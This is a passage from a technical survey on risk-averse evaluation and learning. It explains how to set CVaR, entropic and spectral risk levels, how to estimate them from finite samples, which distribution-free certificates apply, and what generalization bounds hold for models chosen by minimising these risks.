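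The loss values alone do not determine which strategy is right. A's loss of 6 might come from a neglected minority or a careless annotator, and CVaR_0.2 gives it half the total weight while the average of the eight smallest losses gives it none. Choosing between them requires inspecting a sample of high-loss examples or knowing how the labels were made. Holland and Tanabe also point out that, with heavy-tailed data, a robust estimator can limit the effect of extreme losses while still estimating the true mean, whereas an inverted OCE changes the quantity being estimated.

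### Setting α, γ or a spectrum

For a hidden minority, α should be the population share of the smallest group that the model must protect. For distribution shift, it should be 1/M. In both cases, a smaller α gives a wider guarantee but makes the bound more pessimistic and the estimate noisier. It helps to check whether the exact level affects the decision. The choice between A and B is the same for every α below 0.85, so it doesn't depend on whether the minority is 5 or 20 per cent of the population.

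The level γ is harder to set because, unlike α, it has units. Multiplying every loss by c gives

(1/γ) log E[exp(γcL)] = c · (1/(cγ)) log E[exp(cγL)].

The right-hand side is c times the entropic risk of the original losses at level cγ. To keep the same preferences, the user must divide γ by c. CVaR_α needs no adjustment because it scales with the losses.

Changing the units of the loss can change which model is preferred. At γ = 0.1, A has the lower entropic risk. If the losses are in nats and someone converts them to bits but leaves γ at 0.1, the risks become 3.25 for A and 3.21 for B, so B is preferred. The correct level in bits is about 0.069, which preserves the original ranking.

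Users can also choose a level by answering questions about simple gambles. At γ = 1, a fair coin toss between losses of 0 and 1 is as bad as a sure loss of 0.62, and a toss between 0 and 10 is as bad as a sure loss of 9.31. Someone who finds 9.31 too high would want a smaller γ. Under the spectrum 2u, the equivalent sure losses are 0.75 and 7.5.

The same method can recover a spectrum. Under the dual theory, a probability p of losing 1 is as bad as a sure loss equal to the total weight on the worst fraction p of ranks. Asking for the equivalent sure loss at several values of p shows how this total varies with p, and its slope at p is s(1 − p). An answer of 0.36 for p = 0.2 fits the spectrum s(u) = 2u, while CVaR_0.2 implies an answer of 1. Someone who would pay less than the full amount to avoid a one-in-five chance of losing it does not have the risk attitude that CVaR_0.2 represents, though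 they may still want its guarantee for minorities.

Wächter and Mazzoni propose building the spectrum from a local coefficient of risk aversion. For losses, this coefficient is s′(u)/s(u), the proportional rate at which the weight rises with rank. A constant coefficient k produces the exponential spectrum, and a coefficient of (r − 1)/u produces the extremile. Brandtner and Kürsten (2015), in *Decision making with Expected Shortfall and spectral risk measures*, found that the coefficient does not consistently measure risk aversion in the standard economic sense, which covers decisions such as how much to pay for insurance. The coefficient is therefore safer for describing a spectrum's shape than for comparing two people's attitudes to risk.

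### Criticisms of particular spectra

Dowd, Cotter and Sorwar (2008), in *Spectral Risk Measures*, tried to derive spectra from common utility functions by giving the weights the same functional form. Exponential utility leads to the exponential spectrum. For standard normal losses, the resulting risk measure increases with the risk-aversion coefficient k, as one would hope, from 0.278 at k = 1 to 1.080 at k = 5 and 1.945 at k = 25.

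For power utility with a risk-aversion parameter b between 0 and 1, they used the spectrum b(1 − u)^(b−1). As b rises, the utility function becomes more risk-averse, but this spectrum becomes flatter, and at b = 1 the risk measure equals the mean. They also reported that the risk tends to zero as b approaches zero, whatever the loss distribution. Wächter and Mazzoni contradicted this by calculating that, for losses spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the exact risk is 1/(1 + b), which approaches the largest possible loss as b approaches zero.

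| Parameter b | Risk reported by Dowd and colleagues | Exact risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.514 | 0.909 |
| 0.5 | 0.657 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.526 |

The error probably comes from their numerical integration, which divided the ranks into 10,000 slices. At b = 0.1, the spectrum grows without limit near u = 1, so the worst slice alone has about 40 per cent of the total weight. Missing that slice would explain almost all of the error.

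Dowd and colleagues also claimed that adding a constant to every loss could make a spectral risk fall as its risk-aversion parameter rises. Wächter and Mazzoni show that this is impossible. Every spectrum integrates to one, so the constant raises the risk by the same amount at every parameter value and cannot change whether the risk rises or falls with the parameter. For the exponential spectrum, a larger k always moves weight towards larger losses, so the risk never falls as k rises.

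Another complaint was that the exponential risk approaches the mean as k approaches zero, which is what a risk-neutral limit should do. A further complaint was that exponential utility implies constant absolute risk aversion, while evidence favours constant relative risk aversion. That property of the utility function does not carry over to the spectral risk, since every spectral risk both shifts with constants and scales with the losses. Brandtner (2016), in *Spectral Risk Measures*, a comment on the original paper, also attributes its findings to misinterpretations and wrong conclusions. The findings still support a practical warning against copying a utility function's formula into a spectrum and assuming that its parameter keeps the same meaning.

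The objection that CVaR gives no weight to losses outside the tail is sounder. If A's eight smallest losses all rose to 3, its mean would increase from 2.0 to 3.4, but its CVaR_0.2 would still be 5. Dowd and Cotter (2007), in *Exponential Spectral Risk Measures*, point out that CVaR is also neutral towards risk within the tail, so replacing A's losses of 4 and 6 with 3 and 7 would not change it either. Dowd and colleagues exclude CVaR from the risk-averse measures by requiring the spectrum to rise everywhere. That requirement is too strict, since CVaR does penalise spread that moves losses across the edge of the tail.

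How much the objection matters depends on the aim. If the aim is to bound a minority's average loss, neither differences outside the tail nor the spread within it matter. If the model must also serve everyone else, a mixture with the mean gives every loss some weight. Only a spectrum that keeps rising within the tail, however, distinguishes tail losses of 4 and 6 from tail losses of 3 and 7, which have the same average.

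## Estimating the risk of a fixed model

After choosing a risk functional and its level, we still have to estimate the model's risk from its losses on n test examples. We assume these examples are independent draws from the distribution the model will be used on and were not used in training.

### Plug-in estimates are too low on average

For a spectral risk measure, the plug-in estimate is the weighted sum of sorted losses, Σ wᵢL₍ᵢ₎. For an OCE, a sample average replaces the expectation:

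min over λ of { λ + (1/n) Σ φ(Lᵢ − λ) }.

*Some Studies on Stochastic Optimization based Quantitative Risk Management* shows that this estimate converges to the true OCE if the second moment of φ(L − λ) is bounded over the anchors λ searched. Under a further smoothness condition, the error shrinks at a rate of 1/√n.

At any fixed anchor, the expression in braces has the correct expectation. The estimate uses the anchor that minimizes this expression on the sample, so it never exceeds the value at the true best anchor λ*. Its expectation is therefore at most λ* + E[φ(L − λ*)], which is the true OCE. Plug-in spectral risks are also too low on average, because each is a mixture of plug-in CVaRs. The mean is an exception because every anchor is optimal for it.

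Suppose model A's ten losses are the true distribution and we repeatedly draw ten new losses from it:

| Functional | True value for A | Average estimate, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum 2u | 2.96 | 2.86 |
| Mean-variance, c = 1 | 5.20 | 4.88 |
| CVaR_0.1 | 6.00 | 5.17 |

The estimates for the spectrum 2u and for mean-variance have exact bias corrections. The estimate for 2u averages the larger loss over all n² ordered pairs, and leaving out the n pairs that match a loss with itself removes the bias. For mean-variance, the correction is to divide the sum of squared deviations by n − 1. CVaR_0.1 has no such simple correction. Its estimate here is the largest of the ten draws, and 35 per cent of samples contain no 6.

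The bias is often of order 1/n, which is negligible next to sampling noise of order 1/√n. It shrinks more slowly when an interval of anchors is optimal, as for A at α = 0.2. The estimate then behaves like the smaller of two noisy values, one for each end of the interval. For large n, the estimate is too low by about 0.8/√n on average, which is a fifth of its standard error.

### How few losses inform a tail

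With n = 1,000 and α = 0.01, the plug-in CVaR is the average of the ten largest losses. The other 990 losses are used only to identify those ten. The sample may also contain more or fewer than ten cases from the true worst 1 per cent, usually between 4 and 16.

Rarer failures can be missing from a sample altogether. A failure with probability 1/1,000 and a loss of 100 contributes 10 to CVaR_0.01, but 37 per cent of samples of 1,000 contain no such failure, so the user could not detect the risk from those samples.

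When the best anchor is unique, *Some Studies* gives an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval of ±1.96σ̂/√n around the estimate, where σ̂² is the sample variance of φ(Lᵢ − λ̂) and λ̂ is the sample's best anchor. For CVaR, σ̂² is the sample variance of max(Lᵢ, λ̂) divided by α². In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula from the theory of weighted ranked losses.

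For losses between 0 and 1, the standard error of the estimate is at most 1/√(αn). At most a fraction α of losses exceed the anchor, each by at most 1, so the variance of the excess is at most α. Dividing by α²n bounds the variance of the estimate by 1/(αn). The estimate is about as noisy as an average of αn losses, which is the number in the tail.

The normal approximation is doubtful when the tail holds only ten losses. A bound with the same rate holds at every sample size. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

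CVaR_α ≤ plug-in estimate + √(2 log(2/δ)/(αn)) + log(2/δ)/(3αn).

The proof reweights the true distribution with the worst-case weights Q, which never exceed 1/α. The average of Q over the sample is some number q instead of exactly 1.

- If q ≤ 1, the unused weight can go on any of the losses, so the plug-in estimate is at least the sample mean of QL.
- If q > 1, Q/q is a permitted reweighting, so the plug-in estimate is at least 1 minus the sample mean of Q(1 − L).

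Both lower limits have expectation CVaR_α, and both come from averaging variables between 0 and 1/α with variance at most 1/α. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on the difference between an average and its expectation, gives the result.

A different spectrum might give a less noisy estimate, but it would measure a different risk. *Efficient and Adaptive Estimation of Portfolio Weights with Spectral Risk Measures* (Zhou and Yuan, 2026) shows that, for a class of symmetric return distributions and a fixed target return, every spectral risk measure selects the same ideal portfolio. An investor can therefore choose the spectrum that gives the most precise estimate of that portfolio, which is generally not a single CVaR level. This result helps with fitting a portfolio but not with reporting the risk of a finished model, because changing the spectrum would still change the quantity being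 reported.

### Heavy-tailed losses

Mehta and colleagues give a bound that does not require the losses to have a maximum:

E[(plug-in − ρ_s)²] ≤ (4/n) · s_max² · (p/(p − 2))² · (E|L|^p)^(2/p).

The result requires a finite p-th moment for some p > 2 and a spectrum with a finite maximum s_max. The proof first bounds the error by s_max times the area between the true and empirical distribution functions.

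This generality makes the bound loose for small α. For CVaR, s_max is 1/α, so the bound on the root-mean-square error scales as 1/(α√n) rather than 1/√(αn). With losses between 0 and 1, n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the bound is at least 0.63, although the standard error is at most about 0.1.

The moment condition is close to necessary. Even for the mean, the expected squared error is the variance divided by n, so it is infinite when the variance is infinite. Suppose P(L > x) = x^(−1.5) for x ≥ 1. The mean is 3 and CVaR_0.01 is about 65, but the variance is infinite. Typical errors in the plug-in estimate then shrink like n^(−1/3), so halving them takes eight times as much data instead of four.

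An unbounded spectrum can also give a single observation a lot of influence. Under the distortion g(t) = √t, the largest of 1,000 losses has a weight of 0.032, 32 times its weight in the mean.

A common remedy from extreme value theory is to fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for tails, to the losses above a high threshold and calculate CVaR from the fit. This uses more of the sample than the ten largest losses, but the estimate depends on the tail keeping its fitted shape beyond the observed data, and the sample provides little evidence about whether it does.

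### When one loss dominates entropic risk

Entropic risk can be hard to estimate even when the losses have light tails, because exp(γL) may have heavy tails. For example, if L is normal, exp(γL) is lognormal.

Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, illustrate the problem with an insurer whose losses follow a gamma distribution with mean 2.4. For each of several sample sizes, they drew 10,000 samples and found that the plug-in estimate was well below the true risk for strongly risk-averse insurers, even with 500 losses per sample. At γ = 2 the true risk is 3.27. The variance of exp(2L) is about 200 million times its squared mean, so estimating that mean with a standard error of 10 per cent would require about 20 billion losses.

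Physicists face the same difficulty when they estimate the probabilities of rare fluctuations. Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette (2014), in *Convergence of large deviation estimators*, calculate how large γ can be before the estimate fails. For normal losses with standard deviation 1, the losses that contribute most to E[exp(γL)] lie about γ above the mean. The sample has to include losses that large, but its largest value grows only like √(log n). Doubling the usable γ therefore requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

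Ordinary error bars fail once γ exceeds half its critical value, because the variance of exp(γL) depends on E[exp(2γL)], which is then infinite. Between half the critical value and the full value, the sample average of exp(γL) still converges, but its errors are not normally distributed.

Three checks reveal whether one loss dominates:

- **Share of the largest loss.** *Computation of extremes values of time averaged observables in climate models* (2019) accepts the average exponential only while the largest value contributes no more than half of the sum. The threshold is arbitrary but convenient. Model A fails this check at γ = 1, where its largest loss contributes 80 per cent.
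- **Deletion.** Removing A's loss of 6 lowers its entropic risk from 3.92 to 2.40.
- **Straightening.** Once a single loss dominates, γ times the estimate is close to γL₍ₙ₎ − log n, so its graph against γ becomes a straight line. For unbounded losses this is an artefact of the sample. If the losses have a maximum and the sample has reached it, the line is genuine.

None of these checks can detect a failure that never occurred in the sample. The ordinary bootstrap, which estimates the bias by resampling the observed losses, has the same limitation. Sadana and colleagues instead fit a mixture of normal distributions with a component for the tail, simulate new samples from it to estimate how far the plug-in value falls short, and add that amount to the plug-in value. They found that a maximum-likelihood fit did not correct the bias adequately, so they chose the fit to reproduce the effect of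 tail events. As with extreme value theory, the correction depends on the fitted tail.

### One band for every spectral risk

A user who wants to report several risks, or to choose the spectrum after looking at the results, needs bounds that hold simultaneously. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality provides them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical distribution function is within

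ε = √(log(2/δ)/(2n))

of the true one at every loss level. For n = 1,000 and 95 per cent confidence, ε is about 0.043.

If the losses lie between 0 and 1, every spectral risk is then within s_max·ε of its plug-in estimate. Liu and colleagues use this bound to assess many risks from one estimated distribution. The error is at most 0.043 for the mean, 0.086 for the spectrum 2u and 0.43 for CVaR_0.1.

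The CVaR error is so large because the most pessimistic distribution in the band moves a probability of 0.043 to the largest possible loss. This fills 43 per cent of a tail of size 0.1. At α = 0.01 it fills the whole tail, so the upper bound is 1 regardless of the sample.

The table shows how far the true CVaR could lie above the estimate for n = 1,000, losses between 0 and 1 and 95 per cent confidence:

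| Method | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation, largest possible variance | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Finite-sample bound for one CVaR | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| DKW band, valid for every spectral risk | 0.43 | No information |

Part of this imprecision is avoidable. The DKW band has the same width everywhere, although the distribution function can be estimated more precisely in the tails than in the middle. With 1,000 continuous losses, the true probability of a loss below the 500th smallest has a standard deviation of 0.016, compared with 0.003 for the 990th. The Berk–Jones statistic accounts for this difference and gives a band that narrows in the tail.

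### Distribution-free certificates

Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, turned such bands into a general method for certifying a model:

1. Choose a statistic, such as Berk–Jones, that compares the sorted losses with their expected positions in the distribution.
2. Calculate a critical value that the statistic respects with probability at least 1 − δ. This value does not depend on the loss distribution.
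3. Convert it into a lower bound on the distribution function at each observed loss. Between observed losses, assume the worst, and put any leftover probability on the largest possible loss.
4. Calculate the chosen risk for this pessimistic distribution and report it as the upper bound.

The method needs independent, identically distributed losses with a known maximum, but no assumptions about the model. It works for any non-negative rank weights, so it also covers value-at-risk.

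Snell and colleagues tested this approach on MS-COCO, a collection of images containing up to 80 kinds of object. They used 500 validation images to choose one of 500 thresholds for reporting an object, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times with δ = 0.05. The actual CVaR_0.1 was between 0.21 and 0.23, depending on the method. The guaranteed upper bound was 0.971 with a band of constant width, 0.453 with Berk–Jones, and 0.419 with a version of Berk–Jones restricted to the tail.

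The constant-width band is weak largely because it has to cover a choice among 500 thresholds. Snell and colleagues divided δ by 500 to cover them all, which makes the one-sided band about 0.096 wide, almost as wide as the tail of 0.1. For one fixed model, the width would be 0.055. Even the tightest certificates were cautious, since none of the CVaR guarantees failed in the 1,000 trials, although the method allows failures in 5 per cent. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) applies the same procedure to choosing prompts for a language model.

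Chen and colleagues get tighter bounds by adding a multiple of the estimated standard error to the plug-in risk. They use these bounds to decide how strictly to filter a language model's responses. Their guarantee holds only as the sample size n goes to infinity, so it can fail when n is small.

Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, propose an alternative for small samples. The n sorted calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins. If there are no ties, every combination of bin counts for m future losses is equally likely when averaged over possible calibration sets. The method simulates many such combinations, rounds each future loss up to the top of its bin and calculates the risk. The bound is the 1 − δ quantile of the simulated risks. The combinations are not equally likely for a particular calibration set, so this argument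 does not by itself prove the finite-sample guarantee that Shi and colleagues state. The measured coverage is therefore important evidence about whether the guarantee holds.

They tested the methods on medical images, MS-COCO and text labelled with emotions, with 200 calibration losses and 500 test losses. The aim was to keep CVaR_0.2 of the proportion of missed labels or tumour pixels at or below 0.4 with 90 per cent confidence. The table gives the ranges across the three datasets:

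| Method | Trials that met the limit | Average distance from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Berk–Jones restricted to the tail | 100% | 0.32–0.34 |
| Chen and colleagues | 84% | Not reported |
| Shi and colleagues | 93–96% | 0.08–0.14 |

Excess caution can make a model output more labels than necessary. On MS-COCO, the Berk–Jones bound led the model to output an average of 6.8 labels per image, compared with 3.3 under the new method. For a small calibration set, the new method looks the most useful of the three, as long as the deployment data resemble the calibration data.

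Conformal methods use held-out data to choose a remaining setting of a finished model, such as a safety margin. In June 2026, Eom and Ersal (2026), in *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, extended them to spectral risks. For a continuous loss, the spectral risk equals E[s(F(L))·L], so each calibration loss gets the weight wᵢ = s(F(Lᵢ)). The method selects the smallest margin for which

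(Σ wᵢLᵢ + w_max·B)/(Σ wᵢ + w_max) ≤ θ,

where B is the largest possible loss, w_max is the largest weight and θ is the risk limit. The extra terms represent the next, unseen loss at its worst. For CVaR_0.1 and n = 1,000, they make up only about 1 per cent of the total weight.

The penalty is small because the guarantee is weaker, holding on average over calibration sets and new cases rather than with, say, 95 per cent confidence. The method also requires bounded losses that never rise as the margin grows, and exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the examples carries no information. For unbounded spectra, Eom and Ersal cap the weights and tighten θ to compensate. The weights depend on the true distribution function F, which is unknown, so Eom and Ersal estimate it from separate data. They check by simulation that the risk stays within the limit, but their proof does not cover the use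 of an estimated F.

They tested the method on a simulated vehicle avoiding a moving obstacle, with predictions of the obstacle's position that were wrong by half a metre in each direction. They calibrated the margins on 1,000 trajectories and estimated F from another 100. Over 1,000 simulations, Eom and Ersal compared the method with a controller that calculated CVaR_0.1 from 100 samples of the biased predictions:

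| Outcome | Biased samples | Conformal margins |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the risk limit | 52.9% | 6.0% |
| Runs that avoided the obstacle | 67.5% | 100% |

Much of the improvement probably came from calibration data that revealed the bias, and the other controller did not have these data. The remaining 6.0 per cent is consistent with the guarantee, because the method limits the average risk over all trajectories, not the risk of each one.

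## Checking that a minimised risk carries over to new data

Error bars for a model's risk usually assume that someone chose the model before seeing the losses. The bounds in *Concentration Bounds for Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Estimation* (2024), for example, make this assumption. Training breaks it by picking the model with the lowest risk on the sample, which may be low by luck.

Sampling luck distorts estimates of tail risk the most. Suppose ten models each lose 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, and their failures are independent. Each model has a CVaR_0.01 of 1. On 100 training examples, each has a 37 per cent chance of never failing, in which case its plug-in CVaR_0.01 is zero. The chance that at least one of the ten never fails is 99 per cent, and minimising the plug-in risk then selects such a model. The sample understates that model's mean loss by only 0.01 but its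 CVaR_0.01 by 1, the largest possible error.

### One bound for every model at once

The usual remedy is uniform convergence. Let H be the set of models that training could return, ρ(h) the true risk of model h, and ρ̂(h) its plug-in estimate. Uniform convergence means that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|ρ̂(h) − ρ(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H,

where ε shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Because the bound covers every model, it covers the one that training picks. If ĥ has the lowest estimated risk and h* the lowest true risk, then

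ρ(ĥ) ≤ ρ̂(ĥ) + ε ≤ ρ̂(h*) + ε ≤ ρ(h*) + 2ε.

If training stops short of the minimum by some amount, that amount is added to the right-hand side.

When H contains N models, we can bound all of them at once by applying a one-model bound to each with δ/N in place of δ, since the failure probabilities then add up to at most δ. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) describes this argument for the expected loss. Most one-model bounds depend on log(1/δ), so covering N models adds only log N to that term.

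Infinite sets need another measure of size. Rademacher complexity gives each example a random sign rᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and asks how closely some model's losses can follow the signs:

Rₙ(H) = E[ sup over h of (1/n) Σ rᵢ ℓ(h; Zᵢ) ].

A single model has complexity 0, because the random signs average to zero. If the models can produce every pattern of 0/1 losses, then for any draw of the signs some model has loss 1 exactly where the sign is +1, so the complexity is 1/2. If H contains only A and B, and the two lists give their losses on the same ten examples in order, the complexity on those examples is 0.17. If losses lie between 0 and D, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample mean and the true mean differ by at most 2Rₙ(H) plus a term of order D√(log(1/δ)/n), for every model at once.

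### Treating the anchor as an extra parameter

Lee and colleagues extended this result to OCEs. At a fixed anchor, an OCE is an ordinary average, so they treat the anchor as one more parameter of the model:

1. If losses lie between 0 and D, some best anchor does too, so the search over λ covers a bounded interval.
2. The gap between a model's true and plug-in OCE is at most the largest gap, over all anchors in that interval, between the true and sample averages of φ(L − λ).
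3. The pairs (h, λ) have a Rademacher complexity of at most Rₙ(H) + D/√n. The anchor adds little because it is a single number shared by all the examples.
4. Applying φ to the deviations multiplies the complexity by at most the Lipschitz constant Lip(φ), which is the steepest slope of φ over the deviations that can occur.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model's plug-in OCE is therefore within

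Lip(φ) · { 2E[Rₙ(H)] + D(2 + √log(2/δ))/√n }

of its true OCE. The same bound holds for inverted OCEs. For φ(t) = t it is close to the usual bound for the mean.

The multiplier can be large. For CVaR_α it is 1/α, which equals 20 at α = 0.05. For entropic risk with γ = 5 and losses between 0 and 1, the steepest slope is exp(5), about 148. Even with a single model and 10,000 examples, the bound for CVaR_0.05 allows an error of 0.78 at 95 per cent confidence, although the loss cannot exceed 1.

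### Whether small tails cost 1/α

*Gen-DFL* (2025), a paper on generative models for decision-making, attributes the factor 1/α to the CVaR penalty max(L − λ, 0)/α. The penalty's range grows like 1/α, so the paper concludes that any standard concentration bound includes the same factor.

The penalty's range overstates its noise, however. Few examples lie above the best anchor, so for losses between 0 and 1 the penalty's variance is at most 1/α rather than 1/α². The finite-sample CVaR bound for one model already uses this, and replacing δ with δ/N extends it to N models. Bernstein's inequality also limits how far the best model's sample CVaR can exceed its true value, so the selected model's true CVaR is close to the best available. For a finite set, the excess risk is therefore of order √(log N/(αn)), so the full factor 1/α is an artefact of the proof.

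The table shows how far the true CVaR_0.05 could lie above its estimate, at 95 per cent confidence, for 10,000 examples with losses between 0 and 1.

| Method | One model | A million models |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' bound | 0.78 | No information |
| DKW band for each model | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Variance-based CVaR bound | 0.12 | 0.28 |

The error in estimating CVaR from a sample cannot avoid a factor of 1/√α. For a 0/1 loss, Lee and colleagues calculate that the sample CVaR is the smaller of 1 and X/(αn), where X is the number of errors. When the true error rate is α/2, this estimate has a standard deviation of about 1/√(2αn).

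No algorithm can remove that noise. Suppose two classifiers have error rates of 2 and 3 per cent, so their CVaR_0.05 values are 0.4 and 0.6. On 100 examples they make about two and three errors, and choosing the one with fewer errors (with ties broken at random) gives the worse classifier for roughly a third of samples. In general, n examples cannot reliably separate error rates near α/2 that differ by less than about √(α/n). CVaR here is the error rate divided by α, so this difference corresponds to a CVaR gap of about 1/√(αn).

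Entropic risk behaves similarly. For losses between 0 and 1, the large-sample standard error of the plug-in estimate is at most sinh(γ/2)/(γ√n). At γ = 5 this bound is 1.21/√n, which is 2.4 times the bound of 0.5/√n for the mean, rather than 148 times. The worst case is a model with a loss of 1 on about one example in 150 and 0 on the rest, so the large-sample approximation needs a sample large enough to contain several such failures.

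*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) offers another way to handle infinite sets of models. The learner chooses a probability distribution over models, and the PAC-Bayesian bound grows with that distribution's distance from one fixed before training.

### The average loss of an OCE minimiser

People sometimes minimise an OCE even though they care about the mean loss, for instance because emphasising hard examples seems to speed up training. If losses are non-negative, an OCE lies between the mean and Lip(φ) times the mean. This gives a simple but poor guarantee that the OCE minimiser's mean loss is at most Lip(φ) times the best achievable mean loss.

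Lee and colleagues get a better guarantee by relating the OCE to the variance:

C·Var(L) ≤ ρ_φ(L) − E[L] ≤ ½·Lip(φ)·SD(L),

where SD is the standard deviation and C is the smallest value of (φ(t) − t)/t² for deviations t of size up to D. The lower bound holds because the excess disutility is at least Ct², and the mean squared deviation is smallest at the mean. For the upper bound, put the anchor at the mean. The disutility is then at most Lip(φ) times the expected loss above the mean, which is half the mean absolute deviation and so at most half the standard deviation.

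For CVaR_0.2, these inequalities place A between 2.53 and 6.47 and B between 2.26 and 3.70. The true values are 5 for A and 3 for B. The dual form gives a tighter upper bound for CVaR. The worst-case weights have variance at most 1/α − 1, so CVaR_α is at most the mean plus √((1 − α)/α) standard deviations. This lowers the upper limits to 5.58 for A and 3.40 for B.

To bound the mean loss of the OCE minimiser, compare it with h₀, the model with the lowest true mean. On the sample, the minimiser's mean is at most its OCE, which is at most the OCE of h₀, which is at most the mean of h₀ plus ½·Lip(φ) sample standard deviations. The ordinary uniform bound, which doesn't involve φ, connects the sample means to the true ones. The minimiser's true mean loss therefore exceeds that of h₀ by at most

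½·Lip(φ)·SD(h₀) + 4E[Rₙ(H)]

plus a sampling term of order D√(log(1/δ)/n).

As printed, Lee and colleagues' sampling term does not contain Lip(φ). But their proof replaces the sample standard deviation of h₀ with the true one, and Lip(φ) also multiplies the error from that replacement.

The correction does not change the main conclusion. If h₀ fits every example perfectly, the true and sample standard deviations are both zero and the penalty disappears. If it fits almost perfectly, its losses have little spread, so the true standard deviation is close to zero. Markov's inequality bounds the sample standard deviation by √(3/δ) times the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ/3, so the penalty still shrinks to zero with the true standard deviation.

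For an inverted OCE, the penalty uses the standard deviation of the selected model's losses on the training data, which the user can calculate. The upper inequality also gives a reason to minimise the mean loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation. Lee and colleagues tried this on the CIFAR-10 image dataset.

### When risk aversion finds the better average

Minimising an OCE on a sample sometimes picks the model with the lower mean loss more reliably than minimising the sample mean does. Lee and colleagues show this with a two-model example that Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil devised for variance penalties. A steady model always loses 1/2. A risky model loses 1 with probability (1 + d)/2 and 0 otherwise, so its mean loss is higher by d/2.

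Let X be the number of losses of 1 in a sample of n. The sample mean favours the risky model, or ties, when X ≤ n/2. The sample CVaR_α of the risky model is the smaller of 1 and X/(αn), so CVaR makes the same mistake only when X ≤ αn/2. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of that by

exp(−n(1 − α + d)²/2).

With d = 0.1 and 100 examples, comparing sample means fails to favour the steady model 18 per cent of the time. Comparing sample values of CVaR_0.5 fails to favour it with a probability of about one in a billion.

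The example depends on the steady model also having the lower mean loss. If the risky model loses 1 with probability 0.45, it has the lower mean, but minimising CVaR_0.5 selects the steady model more than 99.99 per cent of the time, and more data makes that choice more certain. The steady model is the correct choice under CVaR_0.5 but the wrong one for someone who wants the lower mean. Risk aversion helps find the model with the lower mean when that model's losses also vary less.

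### Rank weights depend on the whole sample

At a fixed anchor, each example's contribution to an OCE depends only on its own loss, whereas its contribution to a spectral risk also depends on the other losses. If one of A's losses of 0 became 7, every loss already above 0 would drop a rank, and its weight under the spectrum 2u would fall by 0.02.

Rank weights are harder to handle than weights fixed in advance, because the data determine which example gets which weight. A lemma in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) shows that fixed weights wᵢ give the same sampling error as 1/Σwᵢ² equally weighted examples. That would be about 0.75n examples for the spectrum 2u and αn for CVaR_α, but the lemma does not apply to rank weights.

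*Uniform Convergence of Rank-weighted Learning* (Khim, Leqi and colleagues, 2020) handles the dependence between weighted losses by splitting the error into two parts. The first part replaces each example's rank in the sample with its rank in the true loss distribution. This makes the weighted losses independent across examples, so standard methods apply to their average. The second part is the error from this replacement, which is small if the weights change little when the ranks shift slightly.

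One error bound for spectral risks shrinks at the usual rate of n^(−1/2) in the number of examples n, provided that losses are bounded, the weights vary smoothly with rank, and the set of models is not too complex. For weights with jumps, such as CVaR's, the bound shrinks only like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four. The rate is slower because a rank error of order n^(−1/2) puts about that fraction of examples on the wrong side of the jump, and the proof uses the root mean square of the resulting weight errors, which is of order n^(−1/4).

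Khim and colleagues suspected that this rate was too pessimistic. In simulations of logistic and linear regression with up to 22,100 examples, CVaR_0.1 and a trimmed mean converged about as fast as a criterion with smooth weights. They estimated the true risks from 20,000 examples, so the comparison is weak evidence about the largest samples. They left open whether any lower bound supports the slower rate.

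For spectral risks, the mixture of CVaRs shows that it does not. Let Δ be the largest gap, over all models and anchors, between the true and sample averages of max(L − λ, 0). The error in every CVaR_α is at most Δ/α. A spectral risk averages CVaRs with a mixture m that does not depend on the model, so its error is at most

Δ · ∫ (1/α) m(dα) = Δ · s_max,

where s_max is the largest value of the spectrum. Lee and colleagues' argument with a slope of 1 bounds Δ by 2E[Rₙ(H)] + D(2 + √log(2/δ))/√n. Jumps in the spectrum therefore do no harm as long as it stays bounded.

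### Unbounded losses

All these bounds assume that the loss has a maximum possible value. *Spectral risk-based learning using unbounded losses* (Holland and Haress, 2021) instead requires only that the loss have finite variance, but its guarantee covers one algorithm rather than every model in a set. At each step, the algorithm nudges the parameters in a random direction, estimates the loss distribution there from fresh examples, and updates the parameters using the resulting weighted loss. The loss must be convex in the parameters, and the spectrum must have a bounded slope, which rules out CVaR.

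To guarantee an expected excess risk below ε, the algorithm also needs on the order of ε^(−8) examples, so halving ε takes 256 times as many. A similar method for the expected loss needs ε^(−6), because it does not have to estimate the loss distribution at every step. Holland and Haress note that subgradient methods for CVaR, which use slopes of the loss, need only ε^(−2). However, ε^(−8) is an upper bound for their algorithm, so it does not show that smooth spectra are harder than CVaR.

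For CVaR with heavy-tailed losses, *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) proves a bound on how far the true risk can exceed its estimate. If the losses have a finite moment of order 1 + λ, with λ between 0 and 1, the bound is proportional to (1/α)(log(2/δ)/n)^(λ/(1+λ)). The rate is n^(−1/2) when the variance is finite (λ = 1) and slows to n^(−1/3) when λ = 1/2. As before, replacing δ with δ/N makes the bound hold for N models at once.

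### Counting orderings to cover many functionals

Liu and colleagues bound the error in estimating the loss distribution. If the empirical distribution function is within ε of the true one for every model and every loss level, then the empirical estimate of every Hölder risk with constant K and exponent p = 1 is within Kε of its true value for every model. A user can therefore train with one of these risks and evaluate the result with several others without a new bound.

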